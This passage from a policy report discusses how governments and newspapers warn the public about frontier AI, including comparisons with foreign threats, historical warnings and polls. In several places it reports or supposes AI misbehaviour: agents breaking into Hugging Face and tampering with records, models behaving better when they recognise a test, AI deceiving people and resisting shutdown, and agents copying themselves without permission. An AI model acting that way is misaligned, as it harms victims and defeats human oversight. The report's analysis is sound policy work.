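This is a reasonable argument for a campaign group choosing its subject. It is much weaker for a government agency, which has to tell citizens about the serious dangers it knows of, including those that do not move them. An agency can still use the findings honestly. Parents are more likely to read a leaflet about children and chatbots than one about "AI risk", and the agency can include how often the harm actually occurs beside the story. If an agency is warning about loss of control, it should name that risk in the title, even if fewer people read the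 warning.

### Testing the draft

Writers are poor judges of whether their own warnings are clear, because they already know what they mean. The easiest test is to show the draft to people from the audience one at a time and ask them to explain it in their own words. Ten readers are usually enough to reveal common misreadings. If 20% of the audience would misread a sentence, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will misread it. If only 5% would, the chance falls to 40%.

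After revising the draft, an agency can test understanding with a short quiz. For the GPT-6 Astra warning, it might ask:

- Did the model damage any real company's software?
- Were its filters against hacking switched on?
- In how many of every 100 runs did it complete an attack?
- How often would it do this outside a simulation?

The correct answer to the last question is that nobody knows. If readers give a number, they have mistaken the simulation for a forecast, and the writer should rewrite the second paragraph. To compare two versions of the warning, the agency should assign readers to them at random. With about 150 readers per version, the agency would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share who answer a question correctly.

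Newspapers rarely have time for this. Some websites test headlines by showing different versions to different visitors, but they usually count clicks, and the bad headline about GPT-6 Astra might well get the most. An editor on deadline can at least show a colleague the headline without the story and ask what they think happened. If the colleague says that an AI attacked real companies, the headline needs changing.

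Governments can be slow too. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, says in *Before It Goes Public* that organizing focus groups and revising a message can take months. In September 2026 it described Echo, a tool that gives officials a quicker first reaction. An official pastes in a draft, and AI personas representing different kinds of Singaporean respond to it. The agency based the personas on transcripts of real focus groups so that their responses would reflect views people had expressed rather than a model's stereotypes.

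The agency tried Echo on a sample announcement of a $2 billion scheme to help employers raise low wages over three years. A persona based on small-business owners objected to the cost and the paperwork. Another, a critical intellectual, asked what would change after the three years. Better wording might answer the first objection, but the second is about the policy itself, so officials would need to settle it before publishing.

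Echo also checks pictures. The agency's example is a British government poster from January 2021 that told people to stay at home during the pandemic. It showed women cleaning, teaching and looking after children while the only man sat on a sofa. Many people took it as a message about housework, and the government withdrew it within days.

GovTech Singapore says that the personas produce hypotheses and do not represent public opinion, and that officials should use them to prepare better focus groups, not to replace them. These limits matter even more for warnings about frontier AI. Personas built from discussions of wages and housing may have no real data behind them when the subject is an AI agent that escapes a test, so the underlying model has to guess. The model may also handle technical terms that would confuse a human reader, so officials would miss the confusion they are looking for.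 An agency warning the public about one company's model should also avoid using that model to simulate the public's reactions.

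## Comparing AI with a foreign threat

Officials and researchers who warn about frontier AI often compare its dangers with more familiar ones, such as hostile states and terrorists. The comparison makes clear that the danger is serious, but it also suggests three things that are all false for some AI risks: that there is an enemy, that the enemy is abroad, and that the government is protecting people from it.

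### The argument and its test

The argument for treating AI like a foreign threat has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments should warn citizens about hostile states and terrorists, even when the evidence is incomplete.
2. Advanced AI is a comparable danger.
3. Governments should therefore warn citizens about AI in the same way.

Few people would dispute the first premise. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a detailed case for the second. It argues that AI belongs with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, because it will add to a nation's power and could also cause mass destruction. Comparisons with electricity or the printing press, it argues, leave out the danger. The paper lists three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that nobody controls.

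A sceptic can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because the size of a danger doesn't determine how to warn about it. When a government warns about an enemy, officials usually have secret evidence, name an opponent, ask people to be watchful and expect the country to unite behind them. That approach makes sense only if somebody intends the harm, if officials know more about it than anyone else, and if unity helps.

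| Feature | Hostile state or terrorist group | Foreign attackers who steal or misuse AI | Accident or loss of control at a domestic developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an adversary with intentions? | Yes | Yes | Usually not, though an AI agent may pursue a goal that nobody chose |
| Does the danger come from abroad? | Often | Yes, though the model may be a domestic product | No |
| Who detects it first? | Intelligence agencies and police | The developer, the victim or an intelligence agency | The developer, the victim or an outside researcher |
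| What must stay secret? | Sources, methods and defence plans | Sources and unrepaired weaknesses | Unrepaired weaknesses and some trade secrets |
| What can citizens do? | Report suspicious behaviour and follow emergency instructions | Install updates and secure their accounts | Almost nothing at home, but they can press for laws |
| What does the government gain by warning? | Often public support | Often public support | Very little |
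| What does it risk by warning? | Its credibility, if no attack comes | Its credibility, and worse relations with the rival | Anger from companies it depends on, and questions about its own oversight |

Comparing AI with a foreign threat works well for foreign attackers but poorly for accidents at a domestic developer. The biggest difference is in officials' incentives, since warning about an enemy tends to help them, while warning about a domestic company can hurt them. A government that treats AI as just another foreign threat is therefore likely to say too much about foreign rivals and too little about domestic companies.

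### Where the comparison holds

Theft of a model's weights is the AI risk most like a foreign threat. In the 1940s the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed American atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union, and a spy at an AI company could pass on a model's weights in a similar way. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) warns that a leak or theft could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond, and calls for protections to be in place before developers build the most capable systems. Intelligence agencies may also learn of a foreign plot before the company does, which is rarely true of other AI dangers.

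Most citizens can do nothing about espionage, so urgent warnings should go to the targeted company and its staff. Voters need to know how well developers guard their models and whether the law requires them to.

The comparison with a foreign threat also fits hostile use of AI. If a foreign intelligence service uses a model to break into hospitals, there is an adversary, officials may have secret evidence about it, and hospitals can act on a warning without knowing how officials got the evidence. Governments have issued such warnings about hackers for years, and AI mainly shortens the time defenders have to respond.

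Governments can also prepare for AI risks using the methods they already use to prepare for attacks that may never come. Wasil and colleagues draw on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. They write a plausible scenario, ask how officials would notice the danger and look for gaps in the response. In their scenario about loss of control, some employees at the developer are worried about national security but don't know whom in government to contact. Wasil and colleagues propose remedies including a hotline with trained staff, auditors inside the companies and regular drills.

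A scenario only has to be plausible to be included, a standard that suits planning much better than public warnings. Officials can hold a drill for an event with a 2% chance of happening, and little is lost if it never does. If they announced every such event to the public with equal urgency, people would soon not know which ones to worry about.

### Where the comparison fails

The US government can pass laws that bind an AI company in California, send inspectors and demand documents, but it has no such powers over a foreign army. Asking citizens to be vigilant about a domestic developer therefore makes little sense when the government has chosen not to use these more effective powers.

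The state also buys from AI developers and promotes them. The US defence department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for removing regulatory barriers and speeding up government purchases of AI. An official who warns about a leading AI developer may therefore be criticizing a government supplier, and may have to explain why the government bought its product, which is not usually a problem for officials who warn about a foreign army.

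AI can also cause harm that nobody intends. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) stress that a superintelligent system would not need hostile aims to endanger people, because pursuing its goals might use up resources that people need. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer who has no malice towards ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant.

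Defenders of the comparison can point out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face pursued a goal, coordinated with each other and tampered with records, much as a human attacker would. But a threat of punishment could not have deterred them, and OpenAI could have stopped the tests. Calling such agents an enemy also leads people to look for someone who gave the order, and Hugging Face's first notice probably had this effect.

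Finally, uniting a country against a rival may make AI more dangerous. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, greater enmity between teams can make a disaster more likely. In one case, two teams have capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. At an enmity of 0.5, both choose full safety. At an enmity of 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If real developers behave similarly, a patriotic campaign meant to reduce the danger could increase it.

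### The record of warnings about real enemies

Even where an enemy exists, government warnings have a mixed record.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, and within months it had launched the first two satellites. American analysts had little idea how many missiles would follow. Newspaper columnists and John F. Kennedy, who was running for president in 1960, warned that the United States was falling behind. President Eisenhower had reasons to doubt this "missile gap", including photographs from secret spy flights, but publishing them would have revealed the flights. In a later history, the CIA (1975) blamed the dispute on an "information gap of major proportions".

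In June 1961 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 long-range missile launchers. In September they made a "sharp downward revision" to 10 to 25, in an estimate now public as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The true number was probably about four. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* attributes the correction to aerial and satellite photography.

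The CIA's talking paper *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) says the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It partly blames people who publicly compared estimated Soviet missile programmes with planned American ones. The agency had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but it was right about the comparison. A worst-case guess about a rival usually looks alarming beside one's own approved budget. Something similar happened in 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and many Americans treated the ambition as a forecast.

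The colour-coded terror alerts that the US government introduced in March 2002 failed in a different way. The scale had five levels, from green to red, and in nine years the national level never fell below yellow, the middle one. The alerts conveyed little besides worry, because officials rarely told people what to do differently at orange.

The sociologist Robb Willer compared terror warnings with President George W. Bush's poll ratings from 2001 to 2004. Bush's approval rose by an average of about 2.75 percentage points after each warning. Terrorism was often in the news when officials gave warnings, so people might have rallied to the president anyway. But the finding gives any government a reason to warn too often. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, later wrote that colleagues had pressed him to raise the threat level just before the 2004 election, and that he had wondered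 whether politics was the reason. Another official at the meeting denied this, and the level stayed the same.

The press made the alerts more alarming. Brigitte Nacos, Yaeli Bloch-Elkon and Robert Shapiro found that the main American television networks gave increases in the threat level much more prominence than reductions. In 2011 the government replaced the colour-coded levels with alerts that describe a particular threat and expire on a stated date. Warnings about AI would benefit from both changes, especially the expiry date, because information about a model's weaknesses can be out of date within months.

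The US government and press together misinformed the public about Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003. In September 2002 The New York Times reported, citing American officials, that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the story on television the same morning, as if the newspaper had confirmed what officials had told it. Specialists at the US energy department thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. In 2004 a Senate committee criticised the public version of the October 2002 intelligence estimate for leaving out many of the doubts in the secret version. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

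The Times admitted in May 2004 that some of its coverage had not been rigorous enough. Reporters at Knight Ridder, a newspaper chain with much less access to senior officials, had talked to lower-ranking specialists and published sceptical stories before the war. An editor who gets an AI story from a White House briefing could similarly call the engineers who ran the test.

By contrast, the main American and British warning about Ukraine proved correct. In December 2021 The Washington Post reported an American intelligence finding that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. Over the following weeks the two governments released more secret intelligence than usual, including intelligence about an alleged plot to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv. Russia denied that it would invade and several European governments doubted the warning, but Russia invaded on 24 February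 2022.

Some of the warnings were wrong or could not be proved. American officials said in early February that Russia might stage a fake video as a pretext for war. When a reporter asked for evidence, the State Department's spokesman offered only his own statement. No such video appeared, perhaps because the warning had spoiled the plan or because the intelligence was wrong. Officials also feared that Kyiv could fall within days.

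### Which warnings people can check

Outsiders could check the main claim about Ukraine without trusting secret sources. Commercial satellites photographed the troops, and ordinary Russians posted videos of tanks on trains. The claim was also specific, and the public could see within weeks whether it was true. The governments could keep their informants secret because so much of the evidence was public.

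The claims about Iraq's weapons could also be partly checked. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited many suspected sites without finding stockpiles, but the invasion began before they had finished. Checking helps only if leaders and reporters wait for the result and take it seriously.

AI is harder to check than an army because it "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues write. They add that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Still, some AI warnings are much easier to check than others.

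| Warning | Who could check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign hackers are using an AI model to attack banks | Banks and security companies, if officials share the technical signs | Within days |
| A developer's agents broke into another company | The victim, and investigators with access to the logs | Within weeks |
| A new model can break into a well-defended network | Independent testers with access to the model | Within weeks |
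| A rival state will have superintelligence in two years | Almost nobody until then | In two years, if people agree on a definition |
| Developers will probably lose control of a model one day | Nobody directly | Perhaps only when it happens |

Officials can make the difficult warnings easier to judge by turning part of each one into a testable prediction. An agency warning that loss of control is coming could predict, for example, that within a year at least one developer will report an agent copying itself to an outside server without permission. If no such report appears, the agency should lower its confidence, but only somewhat, because developers may fail to notice or disclose an incident.

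A successful warning can also look like a mistake. If Russia had withdrawn its troops in response to the disclosures, many people would have concluded that American officials had exaggerated. An agency that persuades a developer to delay a dangerous model faces the same problem. It should therefore record beforehand what it expects to happen if nobody acts, and publish the supporting test results when it is safe to do so.

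### China as the threat

In the United States, much of the talk of AI as a foreign threat is about China. The serious argument for this view is that a rival's lead would itself be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that each state has to worry about its relative power because no central authority protects states from each other. A country with many AI agents would in effect have a larger workforce, and could turn that advantage into military strength. They suggest that AI might one day locate nuclear submarines or make missile defences work, which would leave a rival unable to retaliate. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Spanish conquerors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

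If that is right, a government that never mentioned China would leave out something important. But Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a race for dominance endangers every state, because a country in a hurry could lose control of its own AI, and they do not conclude that the United States should simply race. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead, and they want the threat of sabotage to be stable enough to deter such projects.

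*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the main reason for racing to build superintelligence also makes the race dangerous. Racing is worthwhile only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but the prospect of that advantage would give a rival that cares about survival a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. The paper argues that this danger grows with the size of the expected advantage, and that racing also risks loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Someone who favours racing can reply that letting an authoritarian state win might still be worse, but that reply depends on evidence that China is racing and would reject an agreement.

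That evidence is weaker than much American rhetoric suggests. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the main blueprint for China's AI strategy, focuses on spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. China's newest five-year plan says only that the country will explore paths to AGI, and Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. But China could have secret plans, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek say openly that they want AGI.

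The American companies that talk most about the AI race with China often gain from it. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, ran a newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America must win "the AI war". His company at the time, Scale AI, had won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests, said it would let China take the lead. Transformer recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a vast project to build general AI. He reportedly asked them for billions in funding, and one official decided that it was a sales pitch.

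Transformer's critics could also question its interests. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, works on catastrophic risks and has funded some of the think tanks in the story, as the article discloses. Claims from either side therefore need independent evidence.

The other argument against the race frame is that it hides risks both countries share. If an American developer loses control of a system that spreads across the internet, Chinese computers are in danger too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that both a real race and talk of one can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They suggest describing AI in ways that encourage cooperation. The Transformer article draws on a newer paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh helped write, so the two sources are less independent than they look. But Paul Scharre, a defence analyst,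 reached a similar view in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), where he argues that the arms-race story misrepresents the risks and creates new ones.

The Chinese government also hears warnings meant for Americans. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan's publication made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how the same idea of a race affects Chinese regulation, and cites the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient rules may give its companies a short-term advantage. Each government can then cite the other's lenient rules as a reason to keep its own rules lenient.

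### What race messages do to public opinion

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arms-race messages on 2,000 Americans in June 2018. Participants read one of three short news articles or none. The first article quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on the same risk and on using AI for the good of all people. All participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

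Only the Musk article changed people's views much, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. People who read it also agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment, while the other groups agreed about equally with both. Overall, people weakly favoured both policies, and their answers on the two were almost unrelated. Most had apparently not considered that building weapons against a rival might make it harder to cooperate with it. An official who wants people to weigh the two policies against each other has to explain how they conflict.

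The experiment cannot show the effect of describing AI development as a race, because all participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The security official's message may have had little effect because it mostly repeated this. It is also unclear why Musk's warning worked and Hawking's didn't, since the two articles differed in both speaker and message. Opinions may also have changed since 2018, when few people had used a chatbot like today's.

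More recent polling suggests that Americans care about competing with China, but care more about keeping AI under human control. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Labow adds that Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on human control but differed more on competition with other countries. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so the poll doesn't show which goals they would give up for others.

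Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) gives a similar figure, with 43% of adults saying in June that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, and ranged from 26% of people under 30 to 56% of those aged 65 and over. RAND's earlier *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reported more support for leadership. People can want their country to lead without wanting it to abandon safety rules. A poll reported by TIME found that a large majority of American voters were sceptical of racing China without regulation.

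This attitude may not be limited to Americans. In an experiment across seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people on average preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones.

When Pew asked which country was more advanced in AI, 36% of Americans said China, 12% said the United States, 18% called them equal and 33% were not sure. American companies still build most of the strongest models, so many people seem to believe wrongly that China is ahead. GovAI found a milder version of the same mistake in 2018. An official who says "we must catch up with China" would reinforce it, as talk of a missile gap in 1960 reinforced the false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead.

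### Rules for using a comparison

An official or editor can still use the foreign-threat comparison if it answers a question the reader has. Three rules prevent most of the damage:

1. **Name the shared feature.** "AI is like terrorism" could mean that it is deadly, deliberate, foreign or hard to predict. "As with terrorism, the government has to prepare for attacks it cannot predict" makes one claim, and a reader can judge it.
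2. **Name the most important difference in the same passage.** A warning about stolen models could say: "Foreign spies may try to steal AI models, as they once stole bomb designs. But private companies guard these models, and they decide much of their own security."
3. **Drop the comparison when the difference decides the question.** If voters are judging whether developers should have to let the government test their models, the main fact is that the developers are domestic companies that a legislature can regulate. Talk of enemies would only distract from it.

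Medicines are a better comparison for that last question. A drug company usually means well and its product may be very useful, but the law still requires evidence of safety before the company can sell it. The second rule applies here too. Unlike a drug, an AI model can sometimes recognize that it is being tested and behave better.

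## Measuring what people learned from campaigns and from the news

An agency or newspaper that publishes a warning needs to find out whether people learned anything from it. American pollsters asked about AI many times in 2026, but most of their questions measured worry, which is a poor guide to what people know.

### Why concern is not knowledge

A poll that finds two people "very concerned" about AI doesn't show whether their concern comes from reading OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in or from watching *The Terminator*.

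Concern about AI can also grow without an increase in knowledge. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who felt they knew at least a good amount about AI was essentially unchanged, going from 47% to 45%.

People's own view of what they know isn't reliable either. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. In it, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but when they judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 48% right on average. Random guessing would average 50% if the only options were "accurate" and "inaccurate". Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but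 the average score was 49%.

Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that using AI seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. That is plausible, but confident people may also be more willing to use AI. The difference between 49% and 82% doesn't measure overconfidence, because the 49% is a share of statements and the 82% is a share of people.

### What a sound measure needs

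A sound measure of learning has four parts:

1. Factual questions with known answers, such as whether a person ordered the attack on Hugging Face.
2. A reading before the message and another after it.
3. A comparison group that did not get the message.
4. A check on whether people's confidence matches their accuracy, which psychologists call calibration.

The comparison group matters because people also learn from other sources during a campaign. Suppose a city sends every household a leaflet about AI agents, and the share of residents who can answer a question about them rises from 40% to 55%. In a similar city without the leaflet, the share rises from 40% to 50% because of the news. The leaflet then accounts for about 5 of the 15 points.

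To check calibration, researchers ask people how sure they are of each answer, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. They can then give each answer a Brier score, which is a penalty of (1 − *p*)² for a right answer and *p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is the person's confidence. Lower scores are better. In an invented example, two readers each get six of ten questions right, but the first is 90% sure every time and averages 0.33, while the second is 60% sure every time and averages 0.24. Someone who guessed every answer and reported 50% confidence would average 0.25, so the first reader did worse than a guesser despite knowing as much as the second reader.

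A warning can make many readers more confident than the evidence justifies, and a quiz that only counts right answers would not detect this.

### What earlier government campaigns achieved

Governments have warned the public about new dangers before, but they have more often counted leaflets than tested readers.

In 1953 President Eisenhower's staff planned Operation Candor, a series of radio and television talks to tell Americans frankly about the nuclear arms race. A panel led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had urged the government to be more open. Eisenhower found the drafts too frightening, and the series never went out as planned. The work led instead to his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations that December. In it he disclosed that the United States had carried out 42 nuclear tests and that its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones,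 but his main proposal was about peaceful uses of atomic energy. Because the public never heard the planned talks, we can't measure what people would have learned from them, but the episode does show that officials who sincerely want to be frank may change their minds when they read the drafts.

As part of its civil defence campaigns, the American government issued a booklet, *Survival Under Atomic Attack*, in 1950, and schools soon began showing *Duck and Cover*, a film in which a cartoon turtle taught children to take shelter. University of Michigan researchers surveyed the public for the civil defence agency during the 1950s, so officials had some idea of what people knew. But people also heard similar advice from schools, newspapers and television, so officials could not tell from the national surveys what people had learned from the booklet.

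Few families built fallout shelters, even after President Kennedy urged them to prepare in 1961, but they may still have learned something from the campaigns. Someone who understood hydrogen bombs well could reasonably decide that a cellar in central Washington would not help. Behaviour is therefore a poor measure of knowledge when the recommended action might not work.

British officials planned to distribute a booklet called *Protect and Survive* only if war seemed close. After press coverage in early 1980, the government put it on sale for 50 pence. Critics cited its advice on building a home shelter as evidence that civil defence was hopeless, and the historian E. P. Thompson replied with a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from a few thousand members to tens of thousands over the next few years. NATO's decision in December 1979 to station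 new American missiles in Europe contributed to that growth, and the booklet may have too. It is not known whether the booklet's readers understood radiation any better.

A civic campaign from the same period as the early nuclear warnings was better evaluated. In 1947 and 1948, volunteers in Cincinnati spent six months telling the city about the United Nations through leaflets, meetings and many radio announcements. *Report on an Educational Campaign* (Shirley Star and Helen MacGill Hughes, 1950) compared surveys from before and after the campaign. Knowledge of the United Nations had barely changed, and the campaign had mostly reached people who were already interested. Without the surveys, the organizers could have judged the campaign a success by the number of leaflets they handed out.

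In 2018, Sweden's civil contingencies agency sent a brochure, *If Crisis or War Comes*, to all of the country's roughly 4.8 million households, and it sent out a new version in November 2024. Surveys can show how many people remember the brochure, read it or stored water afterwards, but all households got it at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. Next time, the agency could create one cheaply by randomly choosing some districts to get the brochure a month early and giving people in all districts the same quiz during that month.

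Finland's *Elements of AI* is the closest of these campaigns to this report's subject. The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched the free online course in 2018 to teach the basics of AI to 1% of Finns. The Finnish government later paid to have it translated for the rest of the European Union, and more than a million people have signed up worldwide. The course has exercises, so its teachers know something about what students learned. But people who volunteer for an AI course are unusually interested in AI, and enrolment figures don't show what the rest of the public knows. The course explains machine learning well and discusses bias, privacy and jobs. It treats the idea that a superintelligent machine could escape control mainly as a misconception, which was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now.

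### What official AI education teaches now

In September 2026 the Russian government approved plans to train citizens to use AI safely. The training will cover the basics of how AI works, its potential risks and rules for safe use, according to rzn.info, a Russian news site citing the state agency TASS. The official reason is that existing courses are fragmented, have no common method and miss some age and social groups, so people get contradictory or unreliable information and protect themselves less well. That diagnosis is sensible and would fit many other countries. But a single state curriculum removes errors only if the state's account is accurate, and Russians would have trouble checking it against an independent press.

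The New York Attorney General's guide of October 2026 is narrower. WRVO's *New publication urges skeptical approach to election information produced by artificial intelligence* reports that the guide warns voters about deepfakes, which are fake videos or recordings of real people, and about chatbots that answer simple questions wrongly. In one recent deepfake video, a Texas Senate candidate appears to say things he never said. Attorney General Letitia James advised people to check claims with their election board or with "trusted governmental agencies like my office". Voters can follow this advice immediately, but it will be least useful to those who distrust the government.

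Florida has also concentrated on everyday harm. In March 2026 its governor told state agencies to work on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The state's partner is the Future of Life Institute, which otherwise campaigns mainly about the risks of much more powerful AI.

None of these efforts clearly covers loss of control or AI-assisted weapons, though "potential risks" in the Russian plan could include almost anything. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper and the *International AI Safety Report* do cover them, but people have to go looking for those documents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned about one frontier risk, AI models' hacking skills, but it addressed organizations. So there is no clear example of a state informing its whole population about frontier risks, although a smaller campaign may have gone largely unnoticed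 abroad.

Officials can reasonably leave loss of control out of a household safety leaflet, but not out of civic education, because voters decide who will regulate the developers.

Current courses may also spend much of their time teaching what people already know. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 about how chatbots fail.

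| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong (true) | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| An AI connected to the internet never makes things up (false) | 9% | 24% | 68% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI always tells the truth (false) | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| Generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do (misleading) | 42% | 25% | 33% |

Most people answered the first two correctly, but more agreed than disagreed with the last, which matters most for understanding an agent incident. Some who agreed may only have meant that a chatbot waits for a prompt, so a better question would describe a case and ask whether it could happen. Even so, an official course for Americans would probably teach more by explaining how an agent can do something nobody asked for than by repeating that chatbots make mistakes.

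### The knowledge test in the Future of Life Institute's survey

Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute is one of the few to test what people know about advanced AI. Respondents said whether AI already had each ability on a list, would gain it within some number of years, or never would. The survey also asked whom people trust on AI safety.

Many people knew that AI could already recommend films and translate correctly, and that it could not run a successful company or feel genuine emotions. According to Bryson Gillette, just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans, and fewer knew that it could act to stop people from shutting it down.

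| Score | Correct answers out of 16 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| High | 12–16 | 24% |
| Moderate | 8–11 | 61% |
| Low | 0–7 | 15% |

These labels are generous, since somebody could answer half the questions wrong and still be placed in the moderate group, perhaps by getting the film and translation questions right and the deception and shutdown questions wrong. The answer key also needs a date, because an ability that AI lacked in October 2025 may exist a year later. And philosophers dispute whether a machine has genuine emotions, so that makes a poor factual question.

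Among high scorers, 79% said the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But a person inclined to believe impressive or alarming claims about AI would tick "already can" for deception and for resisting shutdown, and would get both right without knowing anything. The gap may therefore not be evidence that learning about AI makes people cautious, though the sponsor could read it that way. Adding several plausible but false abilities to the list would help separate knowledge from credulity.

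The survey also supports the Rutgers finding on confidence. People who called their own knowledge advanced or expert tended to hold views similar to those of low scorers. For example, 46% of the people who rated themselves this highly supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers.

### The summer of 2026 as a natural test

Between July and September 2026, Americans could read about the Hugging Face break-in, a series of further incidents and a public argument over whether to slow AI down. If news changes what people think, polls from before and after that summer should differ, but the results seem to conflict on whether opinion changed. Reuters/Ipsos found that 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, about the same as in August 2025. Answers to Quinnipiac's question on harm and good barely changed from March to September.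 But YouGov headlined its results *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| Pollster and question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: could AI get out of control and risk humanity's future? (voters) | About the same, August 2025 | 62%, 2026 |
| Quinnipiac: will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (adults) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
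| YouGov: are you concerned that AI could end humanity? (liberals) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, 2026 |
| YouGov: the same question (conservatives) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, 2026 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: is AI having a negative impact on society? (adults) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |

These findings can all be true at once, partly because the polls asked different questions. Someone who told Reuters/Ipsos in 2025 that AI could get out of control could not give a stronger answer in 2026, even if the summer had made them more afraid. Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and a person can become more afraid of runaway agents without expecting harm from the chatbot that plans their meals. In its September poll, YouGov asked how serious the risks are, so people could give a stronger answer if their concern grew.

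The comparisons also cover different periods. Quinnipiac's figure shows a nine-point increase when measured from April 2025 but no increase when measured from March 2026. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes the earlier change from 44% to 55% as "an 11% increase", but it was 11 percentage points, or 25%. The comparison by ideology in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* goes back three years.

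A large change in one group can also look small in a national total. If liberals make up 30% of adults, a 19-point rise among them adds less than 6 points to the national figure. A national average would not show the party split in YouGov's September poll, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Finally, polls of this size cannot detect small changes. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults in March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The September sample was 1,202 adults, with a margin of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. That outlet is close to Hezbollah, but its other figures match Quinnipiac's own release. The margin on the difference between the two polls is √(3.3² + 3.5²), or about 4.8 points, so the measured fall of 2 points is consistent with anything from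 a fall of about 7 to a rise of about 3. The three-point rise in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, could also easily be chance.

### How answer options make a headline

The reported level of concern about AI can depend more on which poll answers are counted than on any event. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported that more than half believe AI could wipe out humanity, which is correct if moderate risk counts, since the three groups add up to 63%. An editor who counted only the first two groups would have reported 37%, and one who wanted to calm readers could have reported 17%.

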